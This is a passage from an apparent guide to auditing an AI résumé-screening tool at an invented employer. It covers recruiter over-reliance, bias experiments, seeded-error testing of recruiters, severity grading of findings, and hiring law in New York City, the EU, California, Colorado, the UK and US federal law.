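*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites a study of software engineering hiring in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. The auditor at the invented employer needs ten minutes to check one report claim by claim. A recruiter who spends half a minute on an applicant can skim the report or the résumé, but can't compare them.

Reviewers can't identify an invented certificate from the wording of the tool's report, because a language model describes it as fluently as a real one. A recruiter who sees a score of 88 before reading the résumé may look for reasons to agree with it and excuse a gap that would otherwise have stood out.

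Recruiters also see only the applicants whom the tool selected. If most of them are suitable, a recruiter who accepts everything will usually be right and will get little practice at finding mistakes. Recruiters never see the applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected, so they may overestimate how good it is.

Reviewers may also underestimate the tool's influence on them. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI was helping to define job requirements, write interview rubrics and summarise candidates. If a model writes the requirements for the payroll job and then reports that an applicant meets them, a recruiter who compares the two is only checking one of the model's outputs against another. Many recruiters felt they had to use AI because of orders from management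 or pressure to work faster. Surati and colleagues warn that recruiters, especially junior ones, are losing the skills they need to oversee it.

### Why the override rate is misleading

A recruiter who agrees with the tool's report is over-relying on it only if the report is wrong, so an auditor can't measure over-reliance without knowing the right answer.

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the tool's outputs that reviewers change. It depends on three things:

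override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the wrongful override rate, *w*, is the share of correct outputs that they change for the worse. Suppose two recruiters each review the hypothetical employer's 1,072 reports, 54 of which contain an invented qualification.

| Recruiter | Wrong reports corrected | Correct reports changed | Override rate |
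|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 49 of 54 | 5 of 1,018 | 5% |
| Careless | 3 of 54 | 51 of 1,018 | 5% |

A low override rate in the employer's logs can mean that the tool is good, that the reviewers are inattentive, or both.

Reviewers can also override good advice, so a high override rate doesn't show that they are catching the tool's errors. Human Resources Online's *When algorithms outdo recruiters in hiring success rates* describes a study of 15 companies and more than 300,000 hires in low-skill service jobs. Judged by how long employees stayed, managers chose worse candidates than the algorithm behind a job test recommended. An auditor should therefore measure wrongful overrides as well as corrections.

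### An experiment with biased recommendations

The widely reported finding that people follow biased hiring advice about 90% of the time comes from *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people in the US, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The scenarios covered eight well-paid occupations that the researchers classed as high status, such as nurse practitioner, and eight low-paid ones that they classed as low status, such as housekeeper.

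In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Names and membership of student or heritage associations signalled their race. These four were about equally qualified, according to ratings the researchers had collected beforehand. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified.

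Participants made their first choice without AI. They then completed three more scenarios with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers scripted the recommendations instead of using a live model. For moderate bias, they used the rates at which three real models had favoured White candidates, or reversed those rates. For severe bias, the recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

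Anyone who chose three qualified people had to pick two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how likely participants were to pick two White candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favouring White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favouring the other group | 25% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
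| The other group only | 9% | 14% |

Without AI or with neutral recommendations, participants chose the two groups about equally often (the difference between 41% and 54% is not statistically significant). Moderately biased recommendations favoured one group about three quarters of the time, and participants chose that group about as often. With severe bias, they followed the recommendations about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and 85% for low-status ones.

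This shows that recommendations influenced people, but not how often people miss a mistake. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse candidate over a better one. The bias was in the pattern across many choices, which is hard to see when judging one job at a time. People might resist more if a tool recommended an obviously weaker candidate.

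The participants in the final analysis were also more attentive than the full group, because the researchers excluded the 345 scenarios (15% of the original 2,300) in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. They excluded other scenarios because of an error in the recommendations.

Participants' opinions of the AI did not reliably show how much it influenced them. Even those who rated its recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only candidates from the other group. An auditor therefore can't find out whether recruiters over-rely on a tool by asking them if they trust it.

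Some participants took an implicit-association test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, in this case to detect associations between race and social status. Participants who took it first selected candidates who didn't fit the stereotypes, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, up to 13% more often.

The evidence for this effect is weak. Task order had a significant overall effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Wilson and colleagues also don't report that the effect was larger when the recommendations were biased. The test may have made people think about stereotypes without making them better at resisting a tool.

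### Do professional recruiters do the same?

Norton (2026) calls the participants recruiters in the headline, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, but Surati and colleagues point out that the experiment did not include human resources professionals. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference to participants' choices, but hiring someone occasionally is different from hiring as a profession.

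Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The human resources staff's pay depended on how well someone they had hired added up numbers. Some participants worked alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Both AIs were conventional machine-learning models, not language models.

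The professionals followed the advice only weakly, choosing the applicant with the better grade about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two steps apart. But the generic AI affected the results. Participants working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The researchers had warned them that relying on the generic AI could lead to discrimination, and the screen showed how gender affected each applicant's grade.

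These results suggest that 90% is too high an estimate for professionals, but the two experiments differed in more than the participants' jobs. In Gaudeul's experiment, the applicants had different qualifications and the participants had money at stake. Most of those participants would have earned more by following the AI, whichever version they had, so ignoring it wasn't always wise.

A third experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, measured recruiters' accuracy directly. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate it was.

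On average, recruiters with AI were more accurate than those without it. But those with the 85% version spent less time on each application and were less accurate than those with the 75% version. The difference in accuracy was significant on a scale that included recruiters' confidence, but less certain when decisions were scored only as right or wrong. The experiment suggests that recruiters may relax when a tool improves, so an employer should retest them after an upgrade.

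Recruiters can also correct a tool. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, a model suggests 100 candidates for each job, and recruiters can also search the CV database themselves. The system hid names and photos from recruiters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) measured the ratio of women's chances of selection to men's in 37,070 jobs where recruiters looked at the suggestions. The ratio was 0.71 for the model's top suggestions, 0.79 for the suggested candidates whom recruiters contacted, and 0.88 for candidates whom recruiters contacted after searching for themselves.

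Recruiters decided when to use the suggestions, so the study can't prove that human review caused the improvement. A more equal ratio also doesn't show that recruiters chose better candidates. Still, recruiters at Jobindex could consider candidates the tool hadn't selected, which the invented employer's recruiters can't do.

### Testing the invented employer's recruiters

Zhao and Wei recommend comparing people who work alone with people who see the AI's output, and measuring corrections, the severity of errors and the time taken. For the invented employer, the test could work like this:

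1. Write résumés and reports for invented applicants, so that no real person loses an interview because of the test. Add one false qualification to some of the reports, modelled on the 15 inventions that the auditor found earlier. Ask two payroll managers to confirm that each would matter.
2. Mix these reports with correct ones in the recruiters' ordinary work. Without correct reports, a recruiter who distrusted everything would get a perfect result. Tell recruiters that the employer runs such tests, but not when.
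3. Give the same résumés to other recruiters without the score or report, to find out how many mistakes people make on their own.
4. Record each decision, the time it takes and whether the recruiter opens the résumé.
5. Show some recruiters a score of 72 and others a score of 92 for the same résumé and report. If more of them would interview the applicant who has 92, the score is influencing them.

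The hazard register called for 50 reports with seeded errors, but the payroll managers reject 10 of the errors as too minor. The auditor mixes the other 40 reports with 160 correct ones. The original pass mark was 45 out of 50, or 90%, so recruiters now have to correct at least 36 of the 40.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Seeded errors corrected | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Correct reports wrongly changed | 4 of 160 (2.5%) |
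| Same false qualifications credited by recruiters without the tool | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Median time per applicant with the tool | 1.5 minutes |
| Median time per applicant without the tool | 5 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval for the correction rate runs from about 31% to 60%, so the review step fails. Recruiters who read only the résumés made the same mistake twice, compared with 22 times among those who had the tool, so the résumés were clear enough and the tool's reports misled the recruiters.

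At this rate, recruiters would correct about 24 of the 54 invented qualifications expected in a year and miss about 30. They would also wrongly change about 25 of the 1,018 correct reports, so about half of their changes would make a report worse.

Even these results may be too favourable, because frequent errors may keep recruiters alert. One in five test reports contained an error, compared with about one in twenty in normal use. Matching the normal rate would mean spreading the 40 errors over 800 reports, about nine months' work. The confidence interval also treats every decision as independent. If four recruiters took part and one made half the corrections, the true uncertainty would be larger, so the employer should look at each person's results.

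### Remedies for the review step

**Deciding before seeing the score.** Recruiters could record a decision based on the résumé before the software shows them the score and report. The score then couldn't influence their first judgment, and the auditor could see how often it changed their minds. None of the experiments above tested this. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose evenly before they saw any AI advice, but didn't revisit those choices afterwards. A recruiter might still abandon a good first decision after seeing the score. Reading all 1,072 résumés first would take about 89 hours a year at five minutes each, so the employer could start with a random fifth.

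**Showing the source text.** Suppose recruiters opened the résumé for 20 of the 40 reports with errors, and corrected 17 of those but only 1 of the others. This would be a good reason to show the relevant résumé lines beside each claim. It wouldn't prove that showing them helps, because recruiters may have opened the résumés for reports they already doubted.

The résumé text should appear automatically, because people may not ask for it. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes a loan experiment in which participants often chose not to see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another. In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, the generic AI influenced participants even when they could see explanations. But those explanations showed how the AI had calculated a grade, whereas a line from a résumé lets the recruiter check a fact. Takano, who missed about half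 of the subtler errors even with a list of true claims, recommends software that highlights differences from the source.

The employer should repeat the test with new errors after making such a change. With 40 errors in each round, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 45% to 75%. Detecting an improvement to 60% would take about 170 errors in each round.

**Sampling rejected applicants.** Neither of these changes helps applicants the tool rejects. The employer could make the hazard register's check of 300 rejected applications routine by reviewing 25 a month. This would find only about 6 of the 59 suitable applicants the tool may be rejecting each year, but it could reveal a problem with the parser or cutoff that the employer can fix for everyone. The Jobindex results indirectly support letting recruiters look beyond the tool's selection. Zhao and Wei also cite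 two studies in which human review after an AI rejection improved applicants' opinion of the employer, though the studies didn't show that the decisions were more accurate.

The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers this guidance and data on their own performance. The invented employer could tell recruiters to correct any qualification that the résumé doesn't support, and to give a job-related reason whenever they change a result. It could also show them the seeded errors they missed. Dell'Acqua gave recruiters similar feedback on their first 12 applications, so they could learn how far to trust the AI before the main test.

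## Grading the severity of what an audit finds

The hypothetical employer's tool has failed several tests. The auditor grades each finding by its impact to show which failure to fix first, because a made-up certificate and a parser that loses years of experience hurt different people, and in different numbers.

### Four dimensions of impact

Most schemes use some version of four dimensions. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), voluntary guidance from a European human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, defines them roughly as follows:

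- **Gravity:** how serious the harm is for the people who suffer it.
- **Number affected:** how many people suffer it and for how long, with attention to vulnerable groups.
- **Reversibility:** how far, and with how much effort, someone can restore those people to their earlier position.
- **Likelihood:** how probable the harm is.

The severity of a finding depends on how serious the harm is, how many applicants it affects and how easily it can be reversed. In hiring, reversibility depends largely on timing. An employer can put a wrongly rejected applicant back on the shortlist before it fills the job, but after that it can only invite them to apply again.

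An audit that measures an error rate has already measured the error's likelihood. The 5% of reports that contain an invented qualification are the same reports as the 54 a year, so grading both figures would count one fact twice. Likelihood needs its own grade only for hazards that nobody has measured, such as applicants hiding instructions in their résumés.

### How four schemes use them

HUDERIA comes closest to what an auditor needs because teams assess each impact separately. An early proposal for it, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), included a formula that added gravity to the number of people affected and gave the total more weight than likelihood. The final version leaves the method to the team but suggests considering both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many.

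The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), also offers guidance. *Impact Matters! An Audit Method to Evaluate AI Projects* (2026) describes it as advice on which topics an assessment should cover, including a system's purpose, possible misuse and effects on people. Organisations set their own thresholds and impact scales, so two employers could follow the standard and still grade the same finding differently.

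Canada grades federal projects that automate decisions on a fixed scale of four levels, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). Departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage of those points a project receives determines its level. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, and questions about impact up to 52.

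A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points can reduce its risk score by 15%. For example, a project with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it at Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but 62 would lower its score to 48% and move it to Level II.

Departments that don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because departments get no credit for safeguards they can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department can get a lower risk score by knowing less. An employer that buys a tool built on a closed model should not copy this rule.

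The Future of Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, published a framework specifically for employment, *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (Gray and Rice, 2026). It lists four factors: the quality and sensitivity of the data, the system's autonomy, how close its output is to the final decision, and how much that decision matters. Gray and Rice suggest combining the factors into a weighted score, using the highest factor as the overall grade, or escalating whenever one factor becomes critical.

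A tool's risk level can depend on whether it is set by the average factor rating or the highest one. Suppose an employer rates a tool that summarises résumés from 1 to 3 on each factor, and gives it 1 for data, 2 for autonomy, 1 for proximity and 3 for significance. The average is 1.75, which is below medium, but the highest rating makes the tool high-risk. A suitability report combines summarisation, which Gray and Rice describe as relatively low-risk, with judging a candidate's subjective fit, which they put at the higher end.

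| Scheme | What the user grades | Where reversibility comes in | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | Each impact | One of three parts of severity | The team chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | A system's effects on people and society | The organisation chooses | The organisation chooses |
| Canada's questionnaire | A whole project | Among the 20 impact questions | Points, converted to four levels |
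| Future of Privacy Forum | A particular use of a system | Within two of the four factors | Weighted score, highest factor or threshold |

### A scale for the invented employer

None of these schemes specifies how many lost interviews are too many, so the employer needs a severity scale designed for hiring. A general scale of AI harm is unsuitable. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the top level for physical harm starts at a million deaths, and all three findings below would probably rank near the bottom of such a scale.

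The invented employer and its auditor agree on these grades before testing. "Losing a fair chance" means missing an interview because of an error by the tool or a rule that the job doesn't need.

| Grade | When it applies | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Each year, 100 or more people, or 5% of any protected group's applicants, lose a fair chance; or anyone suffers harm that could follow them to other jobs, such as an invented criminal record | Stop relying on the faulty part at once |
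| High | 10 to 99 people a year lose a fair chance | Fix it before the next round of hiring |
| Moderate | 1 to 9 people a year lose a fair chance | Fix it within six months |
| Low | Errors occur, but nobody loses a fair chance | Record them and keep watching |

The 5% rule borrows from HUDERIA the idea of considering the share of a group that suffers a harm as well as the number of people. A finding drops one grade if the employer can identify the people affected and reinstate them before it fills the jobs. The invented employer has already filled this year's jobs, so none of its findings drop a grade. If the range of an estimate crosses a boundary between grades, the higher grade applies.

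### Three findings graded

In group B, 128 fewer applicants were selected than would have been at group A's selection rate (95% confidence interval 84 to 172, or 5.3% to 10.7% of group B's applicants). If group B's members share a protected trait, the finding is critical even at the low end of that interval.

That grade assumes the two groups are equally qualified. But the career-gap deduction, which the job doesn't justify, accounts for 96 of the 128 people. Those 96 are 6% of the group, so the finding would still be critical even if differences in qualifications explained the other 32.

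Once the employer drops the deduction, the shortfall is 32 people. The interval runs from 14 more people than group A's rate would give to 78 fewer. Because 78 people are 4.9% of the group, the grade falls to high. The auditor attributes the remaining 32 to the tool until recruiters' own records of applicants' qualifications show otherwise.

**Invented qualifications.** Recruiters miss an invented qualification in about 30 reports a year, but not all of these errors change a decision. The auditor takes the 22 reports with seeded errors that recruiters missed, removes the false qualification from each and asks the recruiters to decide again. They withdraw 7 of the 22 interviews. At that rate, the 30 reports lead to about 9 interviews a year that should have gone to someone else.

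Each step adds uncertainty. When an auditor multiplies independent estimates, a reasonable range is the result divided and multiplied by a factor *f*:

f = e^(1.96 × √(r₁² + r₂² + r₃²))

Each *r* is an estimate's standard error divided by the estimate. The values here are 0.25 for the error rate, 0.14 for the share of errors that recruiters miss and 0.31 for the share that changes a decision. They give a factor of about 2.3, so the range is 4 to 22 people. The best estimate alone would make the finding's severity moderate, but the upper end of the range makes it high.

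The employer then introduces the stricter prompt, the quotations and the separate questions. A check of 300 new reports finds 3 inventions. If recruiters still miss the same share of inventions, about 2 people a year would lose an interview, with an upper estimate of 7, but a new test would have to confirm that share. The severity grade falls to moderate, although the tool still fails the register's pass mark of no inventions.

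At first, nobody knows how many of the 2,928 rejected applicants had a qualification that the tool missed. The number could justify any severity grade, so the finding counts as critical until someone investigates.

The auditor checks the tool's extracted data against 300 randomly chosen rejected résumés, corrects any mistakes, and scores the résumés again. Six applicants now reach 70. That suggests 59 such applicants a year, with a range of 27 to 126, so the finding is still critical.

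Most of the six had two-column résumés. The provider repairs the parser, and a new sample of 300 contains no such errors. But the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 29 people a year, so the grade falls only to high. To bring that upper limit below 10 people, the auditor would have to read about 880 applications in a row without finding an error, which would take 73 hours at five minutes each.

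| Finding | People a year, before | Grade | People a year, after | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's shortfall | 128 (84 to 172) | Critical | 32 (0 to 78) | High |
| Interviews decided by an invented qualification | 9 (4 to 22) | High | 2 (up to 7) | Moderate |
| Rejections caused by an overlooked qualification | 59 (27 to 126) | Critical | 0 (up to 29) | High |

The auditor shouldn't add these numbers together, because someone from group B may also have had a two-column résumé and would then be counted twice. The counts may also leave out some harm. The Council of Europe recommends considering cumulative effects across similar systems, and if one vendor's system rejects an applicant at several employers, that applicant loses more than one interview.

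A remedy lowers a finding's severity grade only after a new test. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) similarly argues that proposing measures in the EU's fundamental-rights assessment isn't enough without evidence that they reduce the risk. Among possible remedies, HUDERIA puts avoiding harm first, then reducing it, then restoring people's position, and finally compensating them. Dropping the career-gap deduction avoids a harm, while a stricter prompt only reduces one. The employer could offer a guaranteed human review in the next round to the 96 people who have already lost a place because of the deduction.

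### Objections to severity grades

**Multiplying ranks can give serious and minor findings the same score.** Many risk scores multiply a rank for gravity by a rank for likelihood. Suppose that once in several years, a tool's report includes a false fraud conviction for a payroll applicant. That finding might rank 5 for gravity and 1 for likelihood, while clumsy wording in nearly every report might rank 1 for gravity and 5 for likelihood. Both score 5, though only the false conviction could ruin someone's career.

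Multiplying ranks is wrong because ranks only put things in order. A gravity of 4 is worse than a gravity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Measured quantities can be multiplied, such as the number of faulty reports and the share of them that recruiters miss. The hypothetical employer's scale avoids the problem by grading a fabricated criminal record as critical even if it happens only once. The scale does have abrupt boundaries, since a finding that affects 99 people is high and one that affects 100 is critical, which is a good reason to publish the numbers beside the grades.

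Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, applied a five-level impact scale to recruitment at a machinery company and a public university. "Moderate" covers hazards that may disadvantage some people, and "high" covers those that may "substantially" affect them. Sensible analysts could easily disagree over which applies, and the method has them discuss their differences until they agree.

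Discussion can correct a misunderstanding, but it can also hide a real disagreement or lead raters to defer to a senior colleague. Raters should write down their grades before they talk, and the published audit should include any differences that remain afterward. Counting lost interviews also helps, because raters then argue more about evidence than about the meaning of "substantially". But setting the threshold at 100 people or 5% is still a value judgment, and applicants should have a say in it.

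A language model isn't a good way to settle how severe a finding is. Narayanan and Vishwakarma (2024), in *GUARD-D-LLM*, built a system in which thirty AI agents rated the severity and likelihood of risks, but acknowledged that the system couldn't tell whether a mitigation worked. Sometimes it is better to give no grade. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) has a four-level impact scale, but its experiments used the same level throughout to avoid "false precision", because the researchers couldn't see how organisations used the software. An auditor who tests a tool for a provider without knowing how employers will use it can likewise report error rates and leave each employer to judge severity.

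**Averages hide harm to small groups.** Suppose 40 of the 4,000 applicants belong to a small ethnic group and the tool wrongly rejects 4 of them. That is 0.1% of all applicants, which would count as moderate, but it is 10% of the group, which makes the finding critical under the invented employer's 5% rule. *AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes a more general measure of how concentrated harm is among the people affected, adapted from a curve that economists use for income inequality. For a single employer, a table with one row per group is easier to check.

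The 5% rule gives noisy results for small groups. If the count is 4 of 40, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. The auditor can follow up with matched applications, since the number of test pairs doesn't depend on how many people from the group apply.

**The client may choose the scale.** If the invented employer set the limits for a critical finding at 200 people and 15% of a group, both of its critical findings would drop to high without any change to the tool. Current guidance could allow this. The final draft of the ISO/IEC international standard lists "risk appetite", the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept, among the factors that can shape an assessment. Gray and Rice's framework lets organisations choose how to combine its factors, and experts from LinkedIn, Workday and two other companies that sell workplace software contributed to it.

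An employer that fixes the severity scale before testing can't adjust it to suit the results, but it can still choose a lenient one. Publishing the raw counts and ranges is a better protection, because anyone can then apply a stricter scale. Canada goes further by setting one scale for all departments and making them publish their results, although each department still answers the questions about its own projects.

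### Writing the verdict

A verdict of "passed" or "unbiased" would tell a recruiter very little. Gray and Rice advise developers not to describe a system as "bias free" or "objective" at all. A useful verdict identifies what the auditor tested and the conditions under which the result holds. The invented employer's might read:

> We tested the model version, prompts and screening rules listed in the appendix, using a cutoff score of 70 and only for payroll clerk jobs. After repairs, two findings are rated high severity and one moderate. Until both high-severity findings are resolved, the employer may use scores to decide which applications to read first, but a recruiter must read every application before rejecting it. Reports must show the résumé line that supports each qualification. We did not test whether the tool is biased by age or disability, whether it resists hidden instructions,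 or whether applicants with high scores do better work. The provider could not tell us what data the model learned from.

Reading the other 2,928 applications would take about 244 hours a year at five minutes each. The employer can compare that with the 73 hours needed for a larger sample. The larger sample would cover only overlooked qualifications, though, and might find more of them.

The verdict separates what the auditor chose not to test from what nobody could find out. Using an open model would not close every gap in what can be found out, because the internal workings of even open-source models can be hard to understand, as Punzi and colleagues point out.

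It also needs a list of changes that require new tests. ISO/IEC's final draft recommends considering a reassessment when the system's purpose, users, data, performance or surroundings change, and completing it before the change takes effect. For the invented employer, the list could look like this:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All of them, including the choice of cutoff |
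| New prompt, screening rule or job advert | Matched applications, qualification pairs and the check for invented qualifications |
| New cutoff | Selection rates, matched-pair results and the sample of rejected applicants |
| New parser or application form | Résumé layouts and the sample of rejected applicants |
| New recruiter screen, or much less time per applicant | Seeded errors |
| New job | A new audit, starting with the scope |

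A new cutoff is the easiest change to check because the auditor can recalculate selection rates and matched-pair results from stored scores without rerunning the model.

The employer may not notice every change. In an example from Gray and Rice, a personnel team sees fewer candidates from one region after a model update and refers the problem to a committee that can pause the tool. The invented employer could look for such changes by scoring the same 50 test applications every month. If one application's score typically differs by 2 points between runs, chance alone should rarely move the average of all 50 by more than about 0.7 points. After a larger shift, the employer should stop using the scores until the provider explains what changed and the auditor repeats the tests.

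## What the law requires and who is liable

The invented employer set its own pass marks and severity grades, but it must also meet legal requirements that depend on where its jobs and applicants are. None of the laws below requires an independent audit that covers all three hazards. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Law | Testing it requires | Discriminatory scores | Invented qualifications | Over-reliance |
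|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A yearly independent bias audit | Sex, race and ethnicity only | No | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The provider's own assessment | Yes | Through its accuracy rules | Yes |
| California's civil rights rules | None, but testing can count as evidence | Yes, for all protected traits | No | No |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 2027 | None | Mainly through other laws | Through a right to correct data | Through human review |
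| UK data protection law | An impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data | Yes, as unfair use of data | Through rights to see and correct data | Through human review |
| US federal discrimination law | None | Yes, but the government disputes how far | No | No |

### New York City's bias audit

Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion for jobs in the city. Under the city's rule, a scoring tool meets that test if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The invented employer's tool would meet the test, because the employer rejects any applicant who scores below 70. If recruiters read every application and treated the score as one factor among several, the law might not apply, even if the score strongly influenced them.

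The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool. The auditor also can't work for the employer or provider during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and each group's rates and impact ratios. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before it uses the tool.

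The law doesn't set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.73 could publish that figure and keep using the tool. But an applicant could then cite the figure in a discrimination case. The audit doesn't cover age or disability. If a tool falsely credited applicants with payroll certificates equally often in every group, the impact ratios might not change.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller judged New York City's enforcement "ineffective" from July 2023 to June 2025, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of published audits. The city had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

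*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the city began proactive investigations in January 2026 and has issued its first real fines, though it names no company that paid one. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. A year of daily unlawful use could therefore bring about $546,000 in fines.

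### The EU's duties for providers and employers

The EU AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. As Punzi and colleagues set out, the provider must manage risks, govern its data, write technical documentation, keep records, tell employers how to interpret the output, make human oversight possible, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

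These duties relate to all three hazards. The data rules require providers to look for bias, and the oversight rules mention the danger of relying too much on a system's output. The accuracy rules could cover invented qualifications, but the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no maximum error rate. A provider could report how well its tool ranks applicants without counting the false statements the tool makes about them. Providers of recruitment systems also carry out their own conformity assessments, without an outside auditor.

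Employers must follow the provider's instructions, assign people with the training and authority to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants they are using it. Applicants can ask the employer to explain the system's role in a decision. An ordinary private employer doesn't have to do the fundamental-rights assessment, which applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services.

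A firm that builds a hiring product on another company's model is the provider of the finished system and is responsible for it. An employer that scores résumés with a general chatbot not offered for hiring may also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, including technical documentation. Few employers could meet those duties for a prompt that a recruiter improvised.

### California, Colorado and the UK

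California's civil rights regulations have applied to automated hiring tools since October 2025. They forbid employers to use a tool that discriminates on any trait the state protects, and require them to keep the tool's records for four years. They don't require a bias audit, but a court can consider whether the employer tested the tool, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results, so an employer that found a disparity and ignored it might be worse off than one that fixed it.

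The state's legislature also passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in August 2026, and the governor had until 30 September to sign or veto it. The bill would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. It doesn't cover hiring, so it wouldn't affect an audit of a screening tool.

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires notices to applicants and lets those who are rejected get an explanation, correct wrong personal data and ask for human review. Accounts of the law conflict, however. Mills writes that it imposes a duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, so an employer hiring in Colorado should check the statute itself.

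The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited several providers of recruitment tools and reported its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected traits. Others guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names, which the ICO considered too inaccurate for monitoring bias. The same objection applies to auditors who fill in missing group data this way. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the providers accepted all of them fully or in part.

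### The US dispute over unequal effects

Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, forbids employers to treat applicants worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that it also covers neutral rules that hit one group harder. The employer had required a high school education or a pass in an intelligence test, neither of which had much to do with doing the job well. Congress amended the law in 1991, and a case now has three steps:

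1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

If the invented employer's group B were women, the rescored applications would be evidence against the career-gap deduction at the first step, and the employer would struggle to justify the deduction at the second step.

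On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department told the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, that its approach to disparate-impact cases was unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who can be liable for the effect alone has a reason to adjust its decisions by race. The opinion gives the example of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after White candidates did better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had discriminated by doing so.

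In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, an unequal effect matters only as a sign that the employer probably intended to discriminate. The Office would have courts presume that selection procedures are job-related, and would let an employer defend a practice by showing only that it is rational or helpful. Applicants would need stronger evidence that the practice caused the disparity and that a better alternative exists. The career-gap deduction might well survive, since the employer could argue that recent work keeps payroll skills fresh.

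The National Women's Law Center (2026) replies that workers have relied on this kind of claim for decades, under Supreme Court precedent, and that it has made employers hold their selection criteria to more rigorous standards. Without it, workers can't make an employer justify an exclusionary rule. This objection is especially strong for language models, because a model has no motive that a court could examine and the employer often doesn't know why one score is lower than another. The effect on a group may be the only visible sign that a tool penalises something more common in that group.

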